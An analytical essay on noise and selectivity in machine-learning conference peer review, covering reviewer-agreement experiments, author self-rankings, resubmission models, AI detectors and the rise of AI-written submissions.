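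The 0.05 correlation among accepted papers is low partly because their scores are all fairly high, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities barely varies. As a rough check, if scores and citations had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers, as observed, and about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so the narrow range of scores explains a good part of the difference between the two correlations, though perhaps not all of it.

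Reviewers in 2014 also answered a question about whether a paper could have a major impact. Their answers predicted citations slightly better (0.16), but the correlation between the two committees' answers was only 0.27, half the figure for the overall score. This weakens the case for a stricter demand for significance, because reviewers seem to agree even less about importance than about quality in general. The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), which Cortes and Lawrence think reflects how clearly the paper was written.

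### Asking the authors

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, such as how many attempts a result took. They also have an incentive to exaggerate, but an author who ranks several submissions can't put them all first. For *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), Su, Zhang and colleagues asked authors to rank their own submissions right after the deadline and promised that the rankings would not affect decisions. They received 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers.

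The conference accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest. Average first-round scores differed only slightly, at 4.80 and 4.50 respectively on a ten-point scale. For 42% of authors, their lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as their highest-ranked one.

Su and colleagues then used the rankings to correct the scores. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but their author thinks the third is better than the second. The method changes the scores as little as possible to fit the ranking, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. They tested it by correcting one reviewer's score and comparing it with the average of the other reviewers' scores. Su and colleagues later reported that the mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two submissions. That shows the corrected scores are less noisy, but the comparison is still with other reviewers'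 opinions.

Citations are a more independent test. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) tracked citations to 1,527 of the ranked papers for 16 months. The papers that authors ranked highest received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, and ICML had rejected 7.

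Su and colleagues also report that authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations better than review scores do. The table compares each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's ranking and then by the final review score.

| Papers | Ordered by | Citations, top paper | Citations, bottom paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted | review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
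| Rejected | author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected | review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

For accepted papers, the advantage of self-rankings over review scores depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other work. Averaged over the 280 authors in this comparison, it adds about 3.5 citations to whichever group it is in. Without it, the gap would be about 10 citations for self-rankings and 11 for review scores. The evidence on rejected papers is better because none had more than 253 citations.

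Authors' rankings of their own papers can be wrong too. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a 2021 survey in which co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Authors might also rank less honestly once rankings affect decisions. They could rank a safe paper low to help a borderline one, or favor a student who is about to graduate. In a trial, ICML 2026 used corrected scores in its decisions. As of May, Su and colleagues expected to report the results later in the year.

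Self-rankings can't set a bar for acceptance by themselves, because they don't say whether one author's best paper is better than another author's worst.

### How much a review says about a paper

To work out what a lower acceptance rate would do, Arbuzov and colleagues built a model of reviewing and fitted it to the NeurIPS experiments. Each paper has a quality *s*, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each review reports that quality plus random noise with variance *v*:

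review = *s* + noise

With *k* reviews per paper, averaging divides the noise variance by *k*. The correlations are then

average score with quality: 1 / √(1 + *v*/*k*)

average scores of two committees: 1 / (1 + *v*/*k*)

With three reviews per paper, setting the second expression equal to the 0.55 measured in 2014 gives *v* ≈ 2.45, so the variance of the noise in a single review is about two and a half times the variance of quality. The correlation with quality is 0.54 for a single review and 0.74 for the average of three.

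A correlation of 0.74 is enough to sort very good papers from bad ones, but not to sort those near the acceptance cutoff. With a 24.5% acceptance rate, the simulated conference accepts 98% of the best 0.5% of papers and 5% of the bottom half. It accepts 74% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, but only 51% of those between the top 10% and the top 25%.

The model also reproduces results that Arbuzov and colleagues didn't fit it to. A second simulated committee accepts 50.5% of the papers the first one accepted, about the same share as the real committees did.

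Cortes and Lawrence estimated much less noise. Their analysis of the 2014 scores split a typical review about equally between the paper's quality and the reviewer's own opinion, which means *v* ≈ 1. But then two committees with three reviewers each should have had a correlation of 0.75, well above the measured 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee seem to have agreed with each other more than with the other committee, perhaps because they discussed the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues' figure fits the comparison between committees, which is the one that matters for decisions. (It would be about 2.9 if they had used the actual 3.6 reviews per paper.)

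"Quality" in this model means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. If reviewers all overrate long proofs or fashionable topics, that bias counts as quality. The model also leaves out controversial papers, which half the field loves and half dismisses. The results below show how closely a conference's decisions follow its reviewers' shared taste. A conference could follow that taste perfectly and still reject a paper as important as the one that introduced the transformer.

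### What a stricter bar would change

Area chairs in the 2021 experiment marked which of their decisions could have gone the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to estimate what would have happened under stricter or looser standards. The last column shows the result for two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | At random |
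|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual list minus borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual list plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the actual acceptance rate, the two committees did 35% better than chance. Under the strictest standard, they did only 8% better. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3. Accepting more papers would have left the improvement over chance at 35%.

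The top row makes strict standards look worse than they need to be, because chairs chose talks and spotlights partly for their broad interest, which is a further matter of taste. Arbuzov and colleagues infer from the 2021 results that the committees would have agreed on about a quarter of their top choices, rather than a tenth, if they had used average scores alone.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 submissions with three reviews each in their simulation. The first row is the share of the truly best papers that get in, where "best" means the top quarter at a 25% acceptance rate and the top tenth at 10%.

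| | 25% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the papers that belong on the list that get in | 63% | 51% |
| Accepted papers from the best 100 | 80 | 51 |
| Accepted papers from the top quarter | 158 | 81 |
| Accepted papers from the bottom half | 26 | 4 |
| Share of the list a second committee would also accept | 51% | 36% |

A stricter bar makes acceptance a better sign of quality. At a 10% acceptance rate, 81% of the accepted papers come from the top quarter, up from 63%, and hardly any come from the bottom half, so someone who reads only accepted papers would waste less time.

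The drawback is that rejection would be much weaker evidence that a paper is poor. The conference would reject 49 of the best 100 papers instead of 20. Of the 150 additional papers it would reject, about 77 are from the top quarter and only 23 from the bottom half. Some of these rejections are unavoidable, since even perfect reviewers who accepted 100 papers would have to reject 150 from the top quarter, but they would accept all of the best 100.

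A student with one excellent paper would have only about an even chance of getting it accepted on the first attempt. Luck would also have a larger effect on the acceptance counts that some employers use to judge candidates.

More reviewers would help, but a conference would need many more of them. In the simulation, a conference with three full reviews per paper accepts 74% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and 10%. Accepting 90% of them takes eight reviews per paper, which raises the reviewing time per submission from six hours to 16.

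In the simulation, a stricter standard means accepting a smaller share of papers based on the same noisy scores. A conference could instead require specific evidence, such as results from several random seeds or a comparison with a tuned baseline. Reviewers might judge this evidence more consistently than they judge a paper's importance.

### Rejected papers come back

So far every paper has had one attempt. Because authors resubmit, a lower acceptance rate also changes how many papers reviewers receive.

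Suppose researchers write *N* new papers per conference cycle, each submission has a chance *p* of acceptance, and authors give up after *T* attempts. In any cycle, the conferences receive *N* papers on their first attempt, *N*(1 − *p*) on their second, *N*(1 − *p*)² on their third, and so on. Adding these up gives

submissions per cycle = *N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*) / *p*

The number of papers accepted is *p* times the total number of submissions, or *N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*). With 1,000 new papers and up to six attempts each, cutting *p* from 25% to 10% raises submissions, and therefore reviewers' work, by 43%, from about 3,290 to 4,690. It also reduces acceptances by 43%, from 822 to 469.

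The result depends heavily on how persistent authors are.

| Attempts before giving up | Submissions at 25% | Submissions at 10% | Accepted at 25% | Accepted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 100 |
| 3 | 2,313 | 2,710 | 578 | 271 |
| 6 | 3,288 | 4,686 | 822 | 469 |
| No limit | 4,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*Queueing to publish in AI and CS*, by damaru2, describes the case in the last row. If authors never give up, every paper eventually gets in, and a lower acceptance rate only increases the amount of reviewing.

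Six attempts is probably too many for the average author. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014, about a third, later appeared at another venue. The true share may be higher, because the search would have missed papers that changed their title. If each attempt has a 25% chance of acceptance, a third corresponds to between two and three attempts in the formula. With three attempts, the stricter bar increases reviewing by 17%, compared with 43% for six.

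A stricter bar might also make authors give up sooner. If they went from six attempts to three when the rate fell to 10%, submissions would drop from 3,290 to 2,710. But authors could also persist longer, because a rarer acceptance is worth more on a CV. Bergstrom and Gross describe another loop in a 2026 model, in which more submissions overload reviewers, decisions become less accurate, and more authors then take a chance on submitting.

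The formula also assigns every paper the same chance of acceptance. If half of the papers had a 40% chance and half had 10%, allowing six attempts per paper would produce about 3,530 submissions, because authors would resubmit the weaker papers more often. Cutting those chances to 16% and 4% would raise the total by 34%, to about 4,740. Submissions therefore still rise when chances are unequal, but by less than when they are equal. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), which simulates researchers with language models, resubmissions made up 61% of submissions after ten years in a version where the number of researchers was also growing.

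Resubmission is one good argument for a higher bar, because every attempt gives a weak paper another chance at lucky reviews. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a paper from the bottom half has about a 5% chance of getting in on each attempt when the acceptance rate is 25%, and less than 1% when it is 10%. Over six attempts, its chance rises to as much as 27% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower one. A paper from the top tenth has an 80% or 51% chance each time, so nearly all of them get in eventually under either standard. If authors keep resubmitting, a stricter bar mostly delays the best papers and keeps out many of the weak ones. This calculation is rough because it treats every paper in a group alike, and the delay can still hurt a student who needs an acceptance this year.

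Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a more careful model in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*. They recommend that a conference set its acceptance threshold above the quality it wants, to allow for papers that get in by luck. They also find that most of the reviewing burden comes from papers just good enough to be worth resubmitting. A conference could therefore reduce the burden by setting its threshold where few papers are close to it, but that would require knowing the distribution of quality much better than anyone does now.

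### Calibration and space at NeurIPS 2025

The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 had to keep judgments consistent across 21,575 submissions. The conference had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs (about 13 submissions each) and 199 senior area chairs (about 108 each). The program chairs say the conference's growth made the review process noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and some popular topics had too few experienced reviewers. To guard against collusion, they also relied less on reviewers' own choices of papers and more on automatic matching.

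When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the program chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. They checked many of the unusual decisions themselves, but didn't have time for all of them. Some area chairs raised new problems after the authors had replied, and those authors had no chance to answer. The program chairs say that another round of replies would have added weeks.

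They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a tiring discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. So a paper can have high public scores but little real support.

Anonymous posts claimed that, because its venues were too small, NeurIPS had made senior area chairs reject about 400 papers that reviewers and area chairs had approved. Zhong names Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang as senior area chairs who publicly objected to rejecting papers for lack of space. The program chairs answered that space played a "negligible role" in the main track. The total number of accepted papers stayed below capacity.

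Both accounts could be partly true. The program chairs acknowledge that they told the senior area chairs about the space limit, so some may have rejected borderline papers in anticipation, which could have left the final total below the limit. A high-scoring paper's rejection doesn't show that space was the reason, because area chairs often overruled scores. There is little public evidence that NeurIPS rejected hundreds of good papers purely for lack of room. Even if the figure of 400 were right, accepting them all would have raised the acceptance rate only from 24.5% to 26.4%.

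### Ranking summaries first

Arbuzov and colleagues think conferences should stop giving every paper a full review. Their proposal ranks short summaries first and saves full reviews for the finalists:

1. An optional automated check turns back the 20% of papers that look least ready.
2. An AI system drafts a summary of each paper in a fixed format covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the type of evidence. The authors correct and approve it.
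3. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader, with no publication record required. Readers put random sets of ten summaries in order from best to worst, which takes about an hour per set. Twenty different readers rank each paper.
4. The top 30% of all submissions become finalists. Three readers review each finalist in full and check whether it delivers what its summary promises.
5. The final decision combines the summary rankings with the full reviews, and the rankings get most of the weight.

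The ranking takes 1.6 hours per submission (80% of papers × 20 readers × 6 minutes), and the full reviews take 1.8 hours (30% × 3 reviews × 2 hours). The total is 3.4 hours per submission instead of six, which would save about 80,000 hours at the size of NeurIPS 2026.

In the simulation the selection improves as well. The share of top-quarter papers that get in rises from 63% to 81%, and a second run would accept 73% of the same list instead of 51%. A lower acceptance rate also does less damage. At 10%, the conference accepts 75% of the top tenth, compared with 51% under the current system. (The same simulation suggests that limits on who may submit would not improve selection.)

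Nearly all of this comes from the untested assumption that a reader learns as much from six minutes with a summary as from two hours with the paper. If so, the average of twenty readings has a correlation of 0.94 with quality, compared with 0.74 for three full reviews. The proposal could still work if the assumption is quite wrong, because averaging twenty opinions removes a lot of noise. With summaries three times as noisy as full reviews, the simulated conference still accepts 71% of the top quarter of papers.

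Errors that readers share are more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove them. A summary can't show that the baseline was badly tuned, so the same inflated result might impress all twenty readers. When Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that readers shared some of the noise, a second run accepted only 56.5% of the papers accepted in the first, not much more than under today's system. They didn't simulate authors who oversell their summaries, readers who rank competitors low, or groups who trade favors. They worry that quick rankings could favor safe ideas that are easy to summarize.

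Parts of the plan have worked elsewhere. Astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA radio telescope rank each other's proposals in sets of ten, and their rankings have been about as consistent as those of expert panels before discussion. AAAI, another AI conference, rejected 37% of its 2021 papers after two reviews, and by one estimate only 2.9% of these would otherwise have been accepted. But in both cases people read the full proposal or paper. Results were less encouraging when two divisions of the US National Science Foundation tried something closer to the plan and began screening four-page preliminary proposals in 2012. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% and 18%, but it also fell by 24% in comparable programs that hadn't made the change.

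The savings would leave authors with more work and less feedback. Approving a summary takes about half an hour, which adds up to as much as 15,000 hours that aren't counted in the estimate. More importantly, the 70% of papers that don't reach the final would get no written review, only an automated report and, if they passed the first check, a rough rank. For students without experienced colleagues, reviews may be the only expert comments they get. A conference could give each paper that misses the final one full review. This would add 1.4 hours per submission, for a total of 4.8, compared with six today.

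## How AI-written papers change the question

A conference that spends six hours of expert time on a submission can no longer safely assume that its authors spent months on it. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes a Nature report about Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, who used an OpenAI tool to write up an experiment he had never performed in 54 seconds. Other systems also choose the idea and run the experiments. In *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of $15 per paper for one of them, the AI Scientist. Sculley and colleagues valued a careful review at $1,000, and at that rate three reviews cost 200 times as much as producing the paper.

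Generating papers with AI increases the incentive to submit them. If an acceptance is worth $10,000 to someone and a paper costs $15 to generate, submitting pays off on average even with a 0.2% chance of acceptance. That person has little reason to submit only one paper, or to read the papers before submitting them.

### More papers, and prose that tells reviewers less

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in Science in December 2025, is the largest study of what happened when researchers began writing with language models. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). To identify abstracts that a model had probably helped to write, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the originals and the rewrites.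 They counted authors as adopters from their first such abstract, and compared their output before and after adoption with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted. They left out the core AI subjects so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the result.

The output of researchers who adopted AI for writing rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89% depending on the archive. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. So some of the extra papers probably come from people who had results to report but found it slow to write in English.

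Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of each preprint's writing from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have been published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern. Complex prose used to be weak evidence that researchers had worked hard on a paper, but if a model wrote it, it now slightly suggests that they hadn't.

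The figures for output are less certain than they look. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They could detect adoption only when an author posted a paper, so the recorded date of adoption may tend to fall in a productive period, which would exaggerate the gain. Authors who heavily edited the model's text would have counted as non-adopters, which would understate it. The data also end before AI agents could run experiments, so we can't infer much from them about the surge in submissions in 2026.

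Reviewers who can no longer judge effort from the writing may rely on famous names and institutions instead. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that this would undo the benefit to researchers who struggle with English. Lipton feared the same harm from the growing number of papers.

### Invented references and placeholder results

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. An author who had checked the references would have removed these, so an invented reference is good evidence of carelessness, and anyone can check whether a reference exists. In 2026, ICLR searched for invented references with software that looked up each submission's references in databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and program chairs checked them again. At least three people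 looked at each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed appeals.

The program chairs called the problem widespread but didn't publish a count. Desk rejections for all reasons came to 4% of submissions, so desk rejections for invented references were at most that share. Invented references are also becoming more common in medicine, though still rare. In *AI代写论文露馅？*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports on a Columbia University study which found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 0.04% in 2023 to 0.57% in early 2026.

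Authors can run the same kind of software before they submit, so a clean list of references will soon show very little, and it never showed that the experiments were real. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (2026), Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers that contain blank placeholders or notes to replace the reported results with real measurements. One paper describes its numbers as "simulated placeholder results".

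Twenty papers are a tiny share of ICLR's submissions, and Shah cautions that the notes don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. But this method catches only authors who forgot to delete the note. If someone had deleted it and kept the numbers, a reviewer would have had to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026 Shah tried a more direct test. Over two weeks he informally picked ten TMLR submissions that were headed for desk rejection and invited the authors to talk about them first. According to 机器之心, one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah met the other seven, who ranged from undergraduates to university faculty.

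He asked basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant, then more technical ones. Only one paper's authors could answer everything. Three papers' authors could explain the general idea but struggled with the details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, who couldn't answer even the basic questions. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported the main results in its abstract. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed their answers, which a detector classified as entirely AI-written.

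According to TMLR, most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. Shah chose a few papers that the journal already considered poor, so the result can't be applied to submissions in general. But that group is no longer small, since TMLR now desk-rejects about 53% of its submissions, up from about 6% in 2023.

TMLR also rejected the paper whose author answered every question, because one of its main conclusions contained a serious error. It invited a corrected version, which it did not do for the other nine. An author can understand a paper and still make mistakes in it, but this one could acknowledge the error and fix it.

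Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours each, which is as long as many full reviews take. (TMLR will use an automated system when it makes interviews a condition of review for some papers in January 2027.)

### Rejecting papers on a detector's score

For its 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, NeurIPS required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains how the track's chairs enforced this rule with Pangram, a commercial AI detector.

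Pangram divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 28% scored 100%. But a short AI-written passage can cause Pangram to flag a whole window, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words and based their decisions on those. The share of papers scoring 100% then fell to about 2%.

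| Pangram score | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | an author had several sole-author submissions, at least one scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | authors said they hadn't used AI, or didn't declare any use | desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | none | evidence requested | 123 |

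In total, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked for evidence on another 123, such as a version history showing that the authors had developed the content before using AI.

The main argument over these rejections is about false positives. The chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference held before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more. That is reassuring, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 2%, or up to about 18 papers out of 969. The chairs also tried 12 ways of using AI on ten short passages. Pangram flagged the uses that the policy clearly forbade and none that it clearly allowed. The 90% cutoff was cautious, since three of the ten ChatGPT-written papers the chairs tested scored below it.

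One rejected author ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. None of these scores alone would have led to rejection, but a 69% could have if the authors hadn't declared any AI use. The scores don't prove that Pangram was wrong, since the chairs may have used AI on those papers. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports a broader complaint that the detector is closed-source, so outsiders can't examine how it reaches a score.

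Even a perfect detector would only show who wrote the sentences. The chairs accept that an author might use AI responsibly and check every line, but they argue that reviewers can't tell which authors have done so, and that authors who use AI extensively should therefore have to document it. This rule is reasonable for position papers, where the argument is the whole contribution. It would work less well for papers about experiments, because the results are just as useful if a model wrote the description. The rule would also exclude more and more papers. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of sampled papers scoring 50% or more rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

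ICLR 2026 had used detectors more cautiously. In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR said it would use detectors only to choose which papers to examine more closely, and would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects careful authors who write with AI, but it takes more human work.

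### How rejected papers can lower the bar

AI-written papers can make a conference less selective even if it rejects every one of them. Shan and colleagues point out that acceptance rates at many conferences have barely changed while submissions have multiplied. At NeurIPS the rate averaged 25.5% from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Suppose a conference accepts a fixed share *α* of all submissions and receives *H* papers by people and *A* automated ones, all of which it rejects. The share of human-written papers that get in is then

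*α* × (1 + *A*/*H*)

Suppose a conference accepts 25% of submissions and receives 2,000 automated papers in addition to 10,000 human-written ones. It then accepts 3,000 papers instead of 2,500. If it rejects all the automated papers, the acceptance rate for human-written papers rises to 30%, although they are no better than before.

Shan and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately flood a conference with worthless papers to help a few real ones get in. That would be expensive. At a conference with 20,000 human-written submissions, raising each human-written paper's chance of acceptance by one percentage point would take 800 automated papers. At $15 per automated paper, someone with ten real papers would spend $12,000 to gain a tenth of an acceptance on average. The gain would be larger if all ten were close to the cutoff. Acceptance chances can also rise without anyone intending it,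 if many people submit weak automated papers in the hope of getting one accepted.

The risk depends on whether conferences aim for a fixed acceptance rate. ICML's rate has risen since 2021, so organizers don't always hold it constant. If they want to hold the standard constant, the rate has to fall as weak submissions increase. A conference that used to accept 2,500 of 10,000 papers, and then received another 10,000 worthless ones, would have to cut its rate from 25% to 12.5%. Some people who object to falling acceptance rates may therefore be objecting to a standard that hasn't changed.

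### AI work worth publishing

AI-written papers can be good. AI systems have proved major theorems and do a growing share of research. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, expects them to produce both good and mediocre papers. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without understanding the problems or why they matter. An author could therefore submit an excellent paper and be unable to answer a question about it.

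The program chairs of ICLR 2027 are more critical of AI-written papers. They write that AI can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims, and that current systems, even when correct, "seem to have poor taste in research questions". Two recent studies test parts of this view.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments when given a problem. They wrote eight tasks typical of AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill mattered less. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was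 twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and every component in them already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, so this result reflects what the tasks reward more than a lack of originality in AI. Models were worse than people at judging whether a gain was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while one leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Without such repeats, an AI-written paper could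 easily report a lucky run as a real gain.

TasteVal doesn't test the ICLR chairs' claim directly, because people chose its problems. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) test it more directly in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. The proposals were much more likely to share a paper's problem than its approach.

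Matching what other researchers did is a strange measure of taste, since a brilliant proposal might match nothing. The model whose proposals matched best, Llama 4 Scout, also got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. So the blind reviews are better evidence. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 published papers on a scale of 0 to 100 without knowing which were which. The proposals trailed by only 4 points on presentation but by 20 on how likely they were to succeed. Those that matched no human paper did worst on this, so they probably weren't overlooked gems. (The reviewers were poor at spotting AI by eye, or at least suspicious: 39% of the reviews of published papers labeled them AI-generated.)

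The ICLR chairs may well be right about the average AI-chosen question. But Zhong and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest models, and one of the six they did test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the published papers on soundness and contribution. An AI also doesn't have to choose the question. A researcher with a good problem can leave the experiments to a model that designs them more efficiently than most experts, and the resulting paper could be valuable even if AI wrote most of it.

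### Does someone have to understand the paper?

One argument for judging only the result is that a correct proof remains correct, and a faster training method saves just as much money, even if its author doesn't understand it. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* cover whether evidence supports a paper's claims, whether some readers would be interested and whether the writing is clear, but not whether the author understands the work. Large teams have also long published papers that no single member could explain in full.

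Some venues want a person to understand the work, partly because people come to conferences to discuss results. The STOC committee sees little use in talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. Conferences also recruit reviewers from among their authors, and someone who doesn't understand their own paper is unlikely to review another well. Employers also treat a paper as evidence of what its author can do. TMLR's editors object that authors now take credit for work they can't take responsibility for.

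These reasons concern the talk, the reviewing and the credit more than the result. STOC's policy partly separates the two. Authors may use AI freely if they disclose it, and at least one of them must explain the work in a video, but the committee still judges the paper, not the video. It is harder to decide what the committee should do with a major theorem whose authors can't explain it. Rejecting the paper would keep an important result out of the conference, while accepting it would give up one of the conference's main purposes.

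The ICLR chairs give a more basic reason, that research "ultimately serves human understanding". On this view, a result that nobody understands is unfinished, even if it is useful. But the author doesn't have to be the one who understands it. Other mathematicians can study an AI's proof and explain it, perhaps better than the person who typed the prompt.

An author's understanding also matters more when the work is hard for others to check. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, so readers don't have to trust the author. Most machine-learning papers report experiments, which reviewers rarely have the time or computing power to repeat. Reviewers have to trust that someone ran the experiments and looked for mistakes, and they have little reason to do so if the author can't explain the paper.

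## What a paper should have to show to be accepted

If reviewers can't assume that someone ran the experiments and looked for mistakes, a conference or journal can ask for more proof. It can also ask for more important results or clearer writing.

These standards can be compared on a hypothetical paper that is sound but incremental. A team changes one step in a known training method and raises its score on a familiar benchmark from 80.0% to 80.5%. The team tunes both methods with equal care, runs each ten times and posts the code. Scores vary between runs by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the gain is almost four standard errors and probably isn't luck.

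| Standard | What a paper must show | Who checks | Likely result for the half-point paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLR's original criteria | evidence for its claims, and some interested readers | an editor and at least three reviewers | accepted |
| NeurIPS 2026, "General" papers | also significance and originality | reviewers and an area chair | borderline |
| Experimental requirements | tuned baselines, ablations, repeated runs, code | mostly the authors themselves | passes |
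| TMLR from January 2027 | a more ambitious project that its authors understand | editors, reviewers and, for some papers, an automated interviewer | probably rejected |
| STOC 2027's new rules | named authors, a public paper and a video | the program committee | meets the rules, but not STOC's high bar |
| AI soundness review | no errors that an AI system can find | an AI system | passes, perhaps with minor complaints |

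### Sound but modest

TMLR originally judged a submission by whether the evidence supports its claims and whether at least some readers would want to know its findings. In early August 2026, its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* still told editors to accept papers that met both criteria, "even if the contribution or significance of the work is modest".

The question about readers is deliberately easy to satisfy. Reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would, and they aren't allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't set a record. TMLR's example of a paper that could fail is a class report that re-runs published experiments without finding anything general. The half-point paper passes because people who already use the method could adopt the change.

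Authors can answer doubts about their evidence by running more experiments or by claiming less. Suppose a team's change raises the score on one benchmark by half a point, and the team writes that the change improves training in general. A reviewer could ask for results on other benchmarks, and the team could reply by limiting its claim to the benchmark it tested. This option lets people without much computing power still write sound papers.

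TMLR judges importance separately from acceptance, by certifying some accepted papers. "Featured" papers would probably earn a talk or spotlight at a top conference. The editors can name a paper "Outstanding" a year or more after publication, when they have seen what became of it. Certified papers can also qualify for presentation at the main conferences, and 64 of the 88 papers in NeurIPS's 2026 Journal Track came from TMLR. This system fits the evidence from NeurIPS 2014 that reviewers recognize poor papers better than important ones, because a paper whose importance they underestimate misses certification but is still published. Employers could start counting only certified papers, though, which would make certification matter as much as acceptance does now.

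This standard is stricter than it sounds. TMLR desk-rejects about 53% of its submissions, so it can accept at most about 47%. It has also had trouble with volume. According to *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and by June 2026 was receiving that many every 19 days, a rise from about 3,000 a year to 9,600. TMLR's guidelines set a default of 12 papers a year for each action editor (its equivalent of an area chair), so 9,600 submissions would require 800 editors. Accepting modest papers may have attracted some of these submissions, but submissions to ICLR and ICML, which demand more significance, also at least doubled in a year.

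### Different standards for different kinds of paper

For its 2026 main track, NeurIPS (2026) had authors choose one of five contribution types. Reviewers fill in the same form for every type, but they interpret quality, clarity, significance and originality differently:

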